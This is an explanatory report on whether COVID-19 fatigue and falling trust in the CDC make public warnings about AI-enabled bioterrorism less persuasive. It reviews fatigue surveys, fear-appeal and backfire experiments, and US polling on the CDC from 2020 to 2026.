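# Pandemic fatigue and distrust of health agencies as limits on warnings about AI-enabled bioterrorism

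## What fatigue, distrust and backfire mean, and the three claims at issue

An AI-biology warning is a public claim that artificial intelligence could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Company executives, researchers and campaigners have issued many such warnings since 2023, often using the example of an engineered pandemic, in which someone with bad intentions and modest training uses an AI system to help build a virus that then spreads. The people hearing these warnings have lived through COVID-19. Some are tired of hearing about pandemics, and some no longer believe the officials and scientists who warn about them. The example may still persuade them, or it may put them off AI warnings altogether, whether or not the danger is real. Most of the research on this question comes from the United States.

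### Why warnings about AI borrow the pandemic

Part of the reason is that contagion lets one person do enormous damage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill millions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes the essay, cautions that such warnings rest on limited evidence, since no one has yet carried out such an attack. Much of the technical dispute is about uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with the internet and other tools.

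Familiarity is the other part. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, about the risks of synthetic biology in 2023, he said he did not want "another synthetic pathogen" to cause a global pandemic, and added, "I think we can all agree that wasn't a great experience." Ridley (2023), in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI*, quotes the exchange with approval, though his own target is the virologists. Altman's "another" shows that the example of COVID-19 also brings in the arguments over whether the virus came from a laboratory and over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property.

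On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known statement to mention AI and pandemics together, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The sentence makes no claim about biology and mentions pandemics only to show how seriously the risk from AI should be taken. In a warning about AI and biology, the pandemic is the harm itself. A person worn out by COVID-19 might react badly to either, though the extinction statement mentions pandemics only in passing.

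Communicators who find that the pandemic example fails can use other biological examples. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson criticize a fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their argument that pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for non-transmissible agents and chemical weapons, which take different technical steps to make.

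### Tired people and distrustful people

The term pandemic fatigue spread in 2020, when European governments told the World Health Organization (WHO) that their populations were losing the will to follow pandemic rules. WHO's European office responded with a policy framework, *Pandemic fatigue* (2020), whose first version defines the term as "demotivation to follow recommended protective behaviours, emerging gradually over time". People in this state take fewer precautions, make less effort to stay informed and come to see the virus as less risky. According to the framework, this happens because the threat seems smaller as people get used to it while the burdens of restrictions grow, and some people eventually see the response as worse than the disease.

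In November 2020 WHO changed the wording to "distress which can result in demotivation", which made demotivation a possible result of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. The framework's lead authors conceded, in BMJ's *How can we overcome pandemic fatigue in 2021?* (2021), that the literature had no good definition. The psychologists Michie, West and Harvey, in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, doubted that the word was helpful. They argued that British surveys at that point showed no steady decline in compliance, and that people who broke the rules because they needed the wages or had lost confidence in the government were not suffering from fatigue.

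That objection matters more for AI than it did for masks. If someone ignores a warning because they think the last one was a lie, a break from warnings will not help.

According to Bollyky and Petersen (2024), in *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response*, people see a government as trustworthy when they think it is competent and acts for the common good. Distrust here means doubt about either its competence or its motives. Bollyky and Petersen also argue that fatigue feeds distrust, partly by sending people towards alternative media, so the same person will often have both. The two still predict different behaviour, because a tired reader skips an article about AI and viruses, while a distrustful one may read all of it and come away angrier.

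Neither idea applies directly to warnings about AI. WHO was describing people living under rules during an epidemic. People who warn about AI and biology usually ask for attention or support for a law, not for anyone to stay at home. They are also more often technology executives than officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Someone who distrusts the CDC may or may not also distrust Anthropic.

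### Warning fatigue and crying wolf

Warning fatigue is a decline in people's attention or response to warnings because there have been many. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of belief in a source after its earlier warnings did not come true. People use the two terms interchangeably, but a series of accurate warnings could cause warning fatigue without causing the cry-wolf effect.

Brenda Mackie, who studied Australian bushfire warnings, found the research on warning fatigue inconsistent. In *Crying Wolf*, Mackie (2011) describes writers who called warning fatigue a myth and then, in the same paper, reported that repeated warnings led to complacency. She also points out that in the older version of the fable about the boy who cried wolf, the wolf is real every time. The villagers come running when the boy shouts, but their noise drives the wolf off before they see it, so they decide he made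 it up. This is the prevention paradox, in which a successful warning can look false because the harm it prevented never appeared. If AI companies tighten their safeguards after a warning and no attack follows, the public will have no easy way to tell whether the safeguards prevented an attack or there was never going to be one.

Roughly three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that much of the earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes showed no such effect, although one analysis of casualty records linked high false-alarm rates to 29 to 40 per cent more deaths and injuries. In their own survey, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms residents thought they had experienced,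 but it did predict whether they acted on a warning. This suggests that false alarms can affect people's behaviour even when people cannot accurately report how many there have been.

Explaining a false alarm seems to limit the damage it does. If the public understands why it happened, they usually still respond to the next warning, according to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). Giving the probability of an event also helps. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a forecasting aid that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and their decisions.

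The analogy with weather fails because a tornado warning covers a stated area for a stated period. A warning that AI could one day help a terrorist has no end date, so it becomes a false alarm only when people decide that it was one.

### Reactance, suspicion and backfire

Reactance is resistance provoked by the feeling of being pressured or controlled. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* summarises the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory that people who sense a threat to their freedom are motivated to regain it, and may do so by arguing, getting angry or disparaging whoever made the threat. Even an attempt to persuade can pose such a threat, and *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of climate appeals in Switzerland, treats persuasion as a form of social pressure.

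Reactance differs from the suspicion behind a charge of fearmongering, the accusation that someone is deliberately exaggerating a warning for their own benefit. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of why people resist messages, lists threats to freedom and concern about deception as separate motives. Someone who thinks a company is exaggerating the threat of bioweapons to raise its share price feels deceived more than pushed around, and a gentler tone might make that feeling worse.

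Backfire means that a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended. It is an outcome that either fatigue or distrust could produce. Writers often use the word more loosely, for any message that has less effect than hoped.

Suppose a researcher runs a message test, a study that compares people's reactions to different wordings. She divides 3,000 American adults at random into three groups of 1,000. One group reads about gardening, one reads that AI could help attackers shut down power grids, and one reads that AI could help someone start a pandemic. She asks everyone whether the government should require safety tests for powerful AI systems. The table gives the share who say yes in three imaginary versions of the result.

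| Result for the pandemic warning | Gardening text | Power-grid warning | Pandemic warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire | 50% | 62% | 43% |
| Null effect | 50% | 62% | 51% |
| Smaller effect | 50% | 62% | 56% |

With groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce gaps of about four points, so 51 against 50 is no detectable change. Only the top row shows a backfire. In the bottom row the pandemic warning raised support, but by less than the alternative did. The gardening group is needed to tell the rows apart, because comparing only the two warnings would show the pandemic version doing worse in every row but not whether it had reduced support. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* applies the same rule to fact-checks, where a backfire must be measured against a baseline taken beforehand or a separate group that never saw the claim.

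Averages can also hide a backfire. If 200 of the 1,000 people in each group distrust the CDC, and the pandemic warning cuts support among them from 34 to 26 per cent while raising it among the other 800 from 54 to 60, overall support rises from 50 to 53 per cent. The researcher would probably miss the drop even if she looked for it, because with only 200 distrustful people in each group, an eight-point gap could be due to chance. Claims about "some audiences" need large samples of those audiences. A researcher who instead checks twenty subgroups after the fact should expect one or two to move the wrong way by chance.

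Research on fact-checking suggests some caution about backfire. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* recounts that the idea caught on after the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections could strengthen false beliefs among people already committed to them. Later tests mostly failed to find the effect. In the experiments of *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections stopped working after a week but did not backfire, with only tentative signs of backfire among sceptical participants. Poor measurement can also create the appearance of backfire. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* notes the concern that many of the studies reporting it relied on a single survey question. Correcting a false belief is a different task from warning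 of a danger, so these findings don't settle whether warnings about AI would backfire, but they do make a null or smaller effect a safer first guess than backfire.

### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

In April 2023, weeks before the extinction statement, a Vox article, *Why we’re scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks* (2023), observed that "warnings we should avoid having another pandemic often get a hostile response". Its author put this down, with a "maybe", to the unpopularity of the sweeping measures of 2020, and found it strange that talk of AI ending civilisation was getting a respectful hearing while dangerous pathogen research met a shrug. If that is right, warnings about AI that lean on pandemics are borrowing from the weaker cause. The remark is a journalist's impression, with no survey behind it, and it concerns support for preventing pandemics, which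 is some distance from support for regulating AI. Getting from there to the worry about AI-biology warnings takes three further claims:

1. Pandemic framing lowers concern about AI, or support for acting on it, in some audiences.
2. People read AI-biology warnings as fearmongering.
3. That reading makes them discount later warnings about AI, including warnings that have nothing to do with biology.

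The claim about framing is the easiest to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a pandemic warning or no warning. If fatigued or distrustful people scored lower after the warning, that would support the claim, especially if the researchers had named that group in advance and a second study found the same. Equal or higher scores in that group would count against it. A poll showing that people who distrust the CDC worry less about AI would prove little, since they may have worried less before hearing any warning.

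The most useful evidence on the fearmongering claim would be a representative survey that asks people why they think the warnings are being made, ideally with the same question about AI warnings on other subjects. If most people thought the speakers were sincere, or were no more suspicious of warnings about biology than of those about jobs or cyberattacks, that would count against the claim. Commentary is easier to find but is weaker evidence. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), wondered whether talk of AI doom was a ploy before a share sale and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likened the warnings to the gain-of-function debate and asked if they were overblown. Both show that the suspicion occurs to informed writers, but not how common it is among other people. Calling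 a warning overblown is also milder than calling it dishonest, and may be reasonable given the thin evidence on uplift.

Discounting is the hardest to establish because it unfolds over time. The best evidence would come from following the same people across several warnings, or from an experiment that showed some people an AI-biology warning and others a different AI warning, then measured how both groups responded to a third. A simple correlation would not be enough, because people who already dislike AI companies will both call the first warning fearmongering and dismiss the next. Researchers would also have to measure trust and persuasion separately, since one can rise while the other falls. Bollyky and Petersen cite studies from the COVID-19 years in which candour about a vaccine's side-effects lowered uptake but raised trust in the speaker. An AI-biology warning could do the reverse,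 winning support now but making the speaker less credible later.

### The rival hypothesis

COVID-19 may instead have made these warnings more persuasive. Most people had known engineered pandemics only from films until 2020, when they experienced school closures and full hospitals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, appealed to that experience when he launched the extinction statement. "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19," he said, arguing for guardrails on AI before it too caught the world off guard.

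Research on natural hazards gives him some support. Trainor and colleagues review several studies in which people who had been through a disaster were more likely to believe the next warning and act on it. Mackie, writing on a similar topic, found the question unresolved, since experience might equally make people complacent. COVID-19 also differs from a tornado because many people remember the restrictions most strongly, and someone who mainly remembers a closed business may hear "pandemic" as a threat from the government.

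The two hypotheses can therefore each be true of different people. If vividness makes a pandemic warning more persuasive, the warning should work best on people harmed by the disease. If resentment makes it less persuasive, it should work worst on people affected more by the rules than by the virus. National averages would hide this difference.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, against roughly 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates asked the following year. The statement's mention of pandemics did not stop most of the voters from agreeing. Testing whether it helped would require showing a second group of voters the same sentence without pandemics.

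## COVID-19: what fatigue did, and how people reacted to alarming messages

During COVID-19, surveys followed populations for months as they grew tired of restrictions, and experiments compared people's reactions to differently worded messages. Nearly all of this work concerned distancing, masks and vaccines, so it applies to warnings about AI-enabled bioterrorism only by analogy.

### Tiredness and political discontent

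For *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues surveyed 49,116 adults in the United States and seven European countries between September 2020 and July 2021. They questioned about 500 people in each country roughly once a month, so they could track how fatigue rose and fell as governments tightened and loosened their rules.

Jørgensen and colleagues measured fatigue by asking people how far they agreed with a single statement, that they could not keep up with the coronavirus restrictions for much longer. WHO defines fatigue in terms of motivation, but the researchers treat it as exhaustion from the burden of complying, so someone who never feared the virus and ignored the rules from the start is not fatigued. Consistent with this view, lonely people scored much higher, and loneliness had more than three times the effect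 of the next strongest factor they examined.

Fatigue rose slowly, by about 5.8 points every six months on a scale from 0 to 100, even after the researchers adjusted for the strictness of the rules and the number of deaths. It rose by about 3.3 points when a country's rules tightened by a quarter of the scale on an index of policy strictness. It fell by 2.2 points when daily deaths rose by about ten per million people, presumably because the rules then seemed to have a purpose. People who warn about AI-enabled bioterrorism cannot count on that effect, because the danger has not yet killed anyone.

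Tired people were also more discontented with politics. The first column below compares the most tired people with the least tired, after adjusting for age, sex, education and income. The second estimates how a person's answers would change if they went from not tired at all to as tired as possible, using the smaller group interviewed more than once, about half of them Danes. All figures are points on a 100-point scale.

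| Attitude | Most tired people compared with least tired | Same person, going from least to most tired |
|---|---|---|
| Government's response is too extreme | +39.5 | +11.6 |
| Worried about own democratic rights | +36.2 | +9.3 |
| Government is hiding important information about the virus | +29.1 | +3.1 |
| Supports protests against the government's COVID-19 policies | +27.6 | +8.7 |
| Distrusts the government | +14.2 | +3.8 |
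| Country needs a strong leader | −3.7 | −1.4 (could be chance) |

The second column is the better guide to what fatigue did, because the first also includes long-standing distrust of government that fatigue didn't cause. When each person is compared only with themselves over time, the link between fatigue and conspiracy belief shrinks to about a tenth of its size. These estimates could still mislead if some other event between interviews, such as losing a job, made people both more tired and angrier. The researchers' checks gave no sign that discontent was producing the fatigue.

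Fatigue alone is unlikely to explain a large national fall in trust, including any fall in Americans' trust in the CDC. If average fatigue rises by about six points in half a year, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fatigue scale adds 3.8 points of distrust, that rise adds roughly a fifth of a point. A minority moved much further than the average, and Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the effect was concentrated among people whom the restrictions hit hardest.

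*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* reports that in four Western democracies, people whose pandemic burden grew became less supportive of their political system and readier to believe and share misinformation, but their solidarity with other people did not decline. Their anger went towards institutions, in line with Michie, West and Harvey's 2020 prediction that fatigue, if it did anything, would make people angry with those they held responsible.

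### Whether tired people stopped complying

Surveys of nearly 239,000 people in 14 countries show that physical distancing weakened during 2020. Five to six months after a country's first restrictions, people reported about 15 per cent less distancing than in the first month, allowing for changes in the rules. Distancing then recovered slightly. Phone-location records from 124 countries show a similar pattern. Mask-wearing, by contrast, rose throughout. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors*, which compares surveys from Hong Kong in March and December 2020, also reports that people kept up hygiene measures while distancing less.

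We would expect this contrast if burdensome precautions wear people down, because staying away from friends is harder than putting on a mask. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that this evidence is indirect, since people may also drop a precaution for other reasons. Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied Germany from the autumn of 2020 and suggested that behaviour may have responded less over time because people saw less risk and trusted the government less, both of which are different from fatigue.

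Reicher and Drury (2021) argued in *Pandemic fatigue?* that "fatigue" misdescribed how the British public was behaving. About 90 per cent or more were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, and 85 per cent supported the lockdown of January 2021. People thought others were breaking the rules because the news covered house parties rather than people staying at home. The main exception was self-isolation, which only about 18 per cent of infected people and their contacts managed. Reicher and Drury attributed this to a lack of money and space. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, though they were just as motivated.

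Compliance can fall and still be high. Reicher and Drury argue persuasively that commentators exaggerated the decline, and their point about self-isolation shows how easily an observer can mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind. Their criticism of fatigue in Jørgensen's sense is less persuasive, because people can be exhausted and still obey the rules. The surveys suggest that many people were exhausted and complied anyway, and that their exhaustion was more evident in their politics than in their conduct.

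Assuming fatigue too early can also do harm. According to Reicher and Drury, the idea served in March 2020 as a reason to delay restrictions in Britain. A public inquiry later found that a week's delay to the lockdown led to 23,000 more deaths in England's first wave (BBC News, *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, 2025). That figure covers the whole delay, whatever its reasons, but it is still a reason not to withhold a true message on the assumption that the public can't bear to hear it.

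### Tired of the rules, tired of the news

People have to listen to a warning even if it imposes no rules, and some people were tired of listening to information about COVID-19. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* (Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues, 2023) presents a six-item questionnaire that separates tiredness with the rules from tiredness with information. Three items concern burdens, such as feeling strained by all the regulations. The other three concern being tired of COVID-19 discussions in the media, being sick of hearing about the disease, and changing the subject when friends bring it up.

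In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen again by September. Tired people reported taking fewer precautions, and the researchers counted seeking information as one of them. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated the demotivating side of fatigue and found that it lowered people's intention to follow health advice. People who trusted institutions were much less tired, and that link was far stronger than the link with age.

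*Prevalence and influencing factors of pandemic fatigue among Chinese public in Xi'an*, an early-2022 survey of 1,354 people, also found that nearly half reported fatigue, which they expressed mostly as being sick of hearing about COVID-19. More frightened respondents were more likely to report fatigue. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work on young adults in which the most fatigued wanted to avoid news of the virus but kept looking for it anyway.

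Information fatigue is therefore the part of the COVID-19 experience that could most directly affect a warning about AI and viruses. Tired people mostly stop listening, so a message test would probably find no effect among them. The Danish and German figures also show that fatigue can lift within months, so fatigue in 2021 is poor evidence of fatigue in 2026.

### Two global experiments on wording

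Experiments, unlike surveys, can show how people react to a particular message. In 2020 a worldwide network of psychology laboratories ran two large trials of the wording of COVID-19 messages.

*In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits* (Dorison, Lerner and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 15,929 people in 84 countries, conducted in 48 languages. Everyone read advice on avoiding infection. Some were told that they could endanger themselves and others if they did not follow it (loss framing), and the rest that they could protect themselves and others if they did (gain framing). The researchers then measured anxiety, intentions to follow the advice, attitudes to pandemic policies and desire for more information.

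The loss-framed message made people more anxious but had almost no other effect. This result held across countries, three versions of the wording and 560 ways of processing and analysing the data. The trial found no clear effect on intentions or policy attitudes, although with about 8,000 people reading each kind of message, it would usually have detected a difference of even a twentieth of a standard deviation. But it had no group that read neither message, so it could show only that the more alarming wording was no better than the gentler one, not whether it was worse than no message.

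Legate, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, did include a group that saw no message. They assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to that group or to one of two messages. One message supported people's autonomy by presenting distancing as a choice they could reflect on and make for themselves. The other was controlling, and used pressure and shame.

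| Outcome | Controlling message compared with no message | Autonomy-supportive message compared with controlling message |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings of defiance | No difference | Lower |
| Intention to keep distancing | No difference | No difference |

Defiance is the outcome closest to reactance. People who read the controlling message were more defiant than those who read the autonomy-supportive one, but no more defiant than those who read no message. The trial found no backfire on intentions either.

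The trial did find that the controlling message, compared with no message, increased controlled motivation, the drive to act out of guilt, shame or fear of what others will think. People who already had more of this motivation were more defiant and less inclined to keep distancing in the long term. That second finding is only a correlation, so the trial does not show that shaming reduces cooperation over time, though it gives a reason to suspect so.

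Events outside the laboratory also suggest that prolonged pressure can do harm. Bollyky and Petersen describe how politicians and vaccinated people condemned those who refused vaccination during the pandemic. Unvaccinated people felt pressured and discriminated against, and groups that already had little trust in the authorities ended up with less. This condemnation lasted for months and came from politicians and relatives, while participants in the experiments read one paragraph on a screen. So the experiments are good evidence that a single stern message does little harm, but weak evidence about a long campaign of them.

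### Fear appeals and the search for backfire

Researchers had studied frightening messages for decades before COVID-19. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers, with a combined sample of 27,372 people, on messages that described a threat to try to change attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, people who saw these messages scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the intended outcome than people in the comparison groups, which puts the typical recipient ahead of about 61 per cent of those groups. The researchers looked for circumstances in which such messages backfired and found none.

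Fear appeals worked better when they also told people they could do something about the threat, and when they asked for a one-off action rather than a lasting habit. Researchers dispute whether they work at all without that reassurance. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it, and that measured actual behaviour. In the six that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Tannenbaum's analysis covers far more studies, but many of them measured what people thought or intended, which is easier to change than what they do.

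Political scientists have looked for backlash on policy questions, which are closer to AI regulation. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments that gave people evidence against their views on contested American issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. They found no backlash, even though they chose conditions that should have favoured it, and concluded that it is much rarer than people suppose. Together with the research on fact-checking, this makes it unlikely that a single exposure to an AI-biology warning would push a large share of its audience towards the opposite view.

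The two global trials do not rule out a backfire among people who lost a business in 2020 and blame health officials, because neither trial examined that group separately. A warning may remind these people of their loss as well as contradict their opinions.

### From staying at home to regulating companies

The main reason to doubt that COVID-19 fatigue carries over to AI warnings is that health officials wanted people to give up work, school and socializing for months, while most AI-biology warnings are meant to build support for rules that mostly burden companies. If fatigue comes from the burden of complying, a warning that imposes no burden should not cause much fatigue.

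Jørgensen and colleagues expect similar trouble in other crises. Their example is climate change, because tackling it could also mean large changes in people's private lives. Michael Bang Petersen, a co-author of the study, has also applied the findings to the energy crisis, according to Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States*. Rules on AI laboratories differ from these cases because they don't require large changes in people's private lives.

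Fatigue affected support for policies as well as behaviour. Wang (2024), in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, surveyed 460 people in mainland China in June 2022 and 450 in December, and found that tired people were less likely to support the zero-COVID policy of lockdowns and mass testing. American support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then levelled off, according to a review of earlier work in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*. The same review describes a German experiment in which a longer lockdown lost far more public support than a more extensive one. But all of these people were judging rules they would have to live under themselves, whereas safety tests for AI models would place no comparable burden on the Americans asked about them.

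Dorison's trial offers a closer parallel, because it measured policy attitudes after a single message. More alarming wording left them almost unchanged. If the same holds for AI, describing an engineered pandemic in more alarming terms should worry listeners more without increasing their support for regulation. But the policies in that trial were pandemic measures, on which most people in 2020 already had firm views. Fewer people have firm views on how governments should oversee AI models, so a message may shift opinion more, in either direction.

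Research on fear appeals gives mixed guidance on warnings about AI-enabled bioterrorism. Frightening messages work best for one-off actions, such as backing a bill or signing a petition. But unlike people warned about flu, who can get a vaccine, people warned about AI-designed viruses can do almost nothing to protect themselves, and they may doubt that writing to a senator would help. On the stricter reading by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, such a warning could frighten people without changing what they do. Naming a specific law and explaining how it would reduce the danger might make people somewhat more confident that acting would help.

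Support that requires nothing of people may also be shallow. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a study of five protective behaviours during the pandemic, concludes that policymakers have to do more than win support for a measure if they want people to follow it. AI campaigners face a similar problem, because someone can agree in a survey that the government should test AI models and never think of it again. A warning that raises agreement by five percentage points may therefore change nothing in Congress.

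The experiments did not test repeated warnings, which is the largest gap in their evidence. Both global trials showed people one message, once, in the first year of the pandemic, when the danger was obvious. Warnings about AI and biology, by contrast, have continued since 2023 without a visible disaster. The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions* discusses surveys from three countries, including Britain and Germany, in which frightened people were at first increasingly likely to comply with restrictions. That link later weakened, and trust did not become more important to make up for it. These are associations between attitudes and not a test of messages, but they fit the idea that fear motivates people less over time.

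The word "pandemic" may still remind some listeners of the restrictions, even when the speaker is not proposing any. To test this separately from fatigue, researchers could give two groups the same warning about an AI-designed virus and the same proposal to test AI models, but tell only one group that another pandemic could bring back school closures and stay-at-home orders. If the resentment is about the restrictions, tired listeners should respond normally to the plain version and badly to the one that mentions closures. If they respond badly to both, they are reacting to the subject or the speaker.

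## Trust in the CDC from 2020 to 2026

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, most Americans trusted the CDC, whichever party they supported. KFF, a health research organisation, found in 2020 that 85 per cent of adults trusted the CDC, including 90 per cent of Republicans. By January 2026, only 47 per cent of adults trusted it for reliable information about vaccines. KFF's president, Drew Altman, blames the decline on "the wars over COVID, science, and vaccines" in *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026).

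Most of the decline in trust came from Republicans during the pandemic and from Democrats after Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025. Anyone studying how distrustful people interpret a warning about AI and viruses therefore has to specify which group they mean and in which year.

### Republicans first, then Democrats

Gallup has asked since 2003 whether the CDC is doing an excellent or good job, so its figures are the easiest to compare over time. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) charts them by party. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of adults who rated the agency excellent or good fell from 64 to 40 per cent, and the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 16 per cent. Ratings then barely changed for three years.

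Good ratings of the CDC fell again, to 31 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in September 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded. This time the fall was among Democrats, whose good ratings dropped from 65 per cent in 2024 to 34 and then 20, while Republican ratings recovered from 19 to 32. Democrats went from rating the CDC 46 points higher than Republicans to rating it 12 points lower. Gallup asked the question of only about 600 people in 2026, so each party's figure could easily be six points out, but chance alone would not usually produce a 12-point gap.

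Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. He replaced the CDC's leaders, and by January 2026 the government had cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Among people who had heard about the January changes, 53 per cent told KFF (2026) that the changes made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14 per cent said more. Among Democrats, 80 per cent said less.

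Polls like these question new people each time, so the party figures could move because people changed party rather than their minds about the CDC. This is less likely to affect the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey at the University of Pennsylvania, which questions the same people repeatedly. Their confidence in the CDC as a source of health information also fell significantly in 2025, according to *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026).

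In a March 2025 poll, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Many Americans say they will lose trust in public health recommendations*, 76 per cent of Democrats expected the new leadership to make them trust federal health advice less, and 57 per cent of Republicans expected to trust it more. A year later, *One Year In* (2026), by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50 per cent of adults trusted the CDC's recommendations, down from 77 per cent. As most Democrats had expected, their trust fell, from 92 to 34 per cent. Trust among independents fell from 77 to 47 per cent. Among Republicans it rose from 63 to 67 per cent, a much smaller gain than they had predicted, although the total would not show Republicans who moved from trusting the CDC "somewhat" to trusting it "a great deal".

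### Why the polls disagree

KFF's polls show trust in the CDC declining from 2020 onwards, but Harvard's show it holding steady between the two falls, at 74 per cent in February 2022, 78 per cent in November 2023 and 77 per cent in spring 2025.

The Harvard and KFF results probably differ mostly because the questions differed. Harvard asked about the CDC's health recommendations in general. KFF asked about the coronavirus in 2020, then about COVID-19 vaccines, and later about vaccines generally, the subject on which the parties were furthest apart. In spring 2025, 63 per cent of Republicans told Harvard that they trusted the CDC's recommendations, while about four in ten trusted it on vaccines in KFF's polls of 2023 and late 2025. Many Republicans evidently accepted the agency's advice on other subjects. KFF's fall from 85 to 47 per cent also compares answers to two different questions, so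 it may exaggerate the loss of trust.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the polls. Harvard's published trend begins in 2022, after the collapse in Republican trust that Gallup recorded between 2019 and 2021, so its steady figure of about 75 per cent shows where trust settled afterwards. Gallup's results were also flat over the same years, at 40 or 41 per cent.

The polls disagree again about 2026, this time over the parties:

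| Poll | What people said about the CDC | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January 2026 | They trust it for reliable vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March to April 2026 | They trust its health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| KFF, published July 2026 | They trust it for reliable health information | 51% | 58% | 49% |
| Gallup, September 2026 | It is doing an excellent or good job | 26% | 20% | 32% |

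Republicans trust the CDC much more than Democrats do in the Harvard and Gallup polls, but in KFF's, Democrats still trust it slightly more. The polls' different treatment of independents cannot explain this. KFF treats independents as a large separate group, whereas Harvard counts those who lean towards a party as members of it. If leaners make up a third of Harvard's Democrats, then even if none of them trusted the CDC, adding them to KFF's January Democrats would lower the figure from 55 to about 37 per cent, still above Harvard's 34.

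Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, who was not involved in the Harvard poll, offers a better explanation. She told Grabenstein (2026), in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, that the pollsters asked about trust in the CDC right after two political questions that referred to the periods before and during the Trump administration. People who have just been thinking about Trump are more likely to answer as partisans, which would lower reported trust among Democrats and raise it among Republicans. Harvard's figures differ from KFF's in this direction.

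Question order probably makes the Harvard reversal look bigger than it is, but it is unlikely to have created the decline among Democrats, because KFF and Gallup also found one. Results also depend on which question pollsters ask. A Democrat who thinks Kennedy is wrecking the CDC can rate its performance as poor and still believe what it says about measles. In 2025, Democrats and Republicans gave the CDC similar ratings in Gallup's polling (34 and 29 per cent, according to Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr*, 2025), but Democrats were still much more likely to view the agency favourably in Pew Research Center's polling.

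Democrats' trust in the CDC appears to have fallen a long way, erasing the old partisan gap. Whether Republicans now trust the CDC more than Democrats do depends on the survey question.

### The distrustful audience changed sides

In Harvard's polling, the share of Democrats who said they trusted the CDC fell from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 63% to 67%. KFF's July figures were 58% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. With the two parties weighted equally, the share who did not say they trusted the CDC was similar in Harvard's 2026 poll (49.5%) and KFF's (46.5%). Most of that group were Democrats in Harvard's poll, but a slight majority were Republicans in KFF's.

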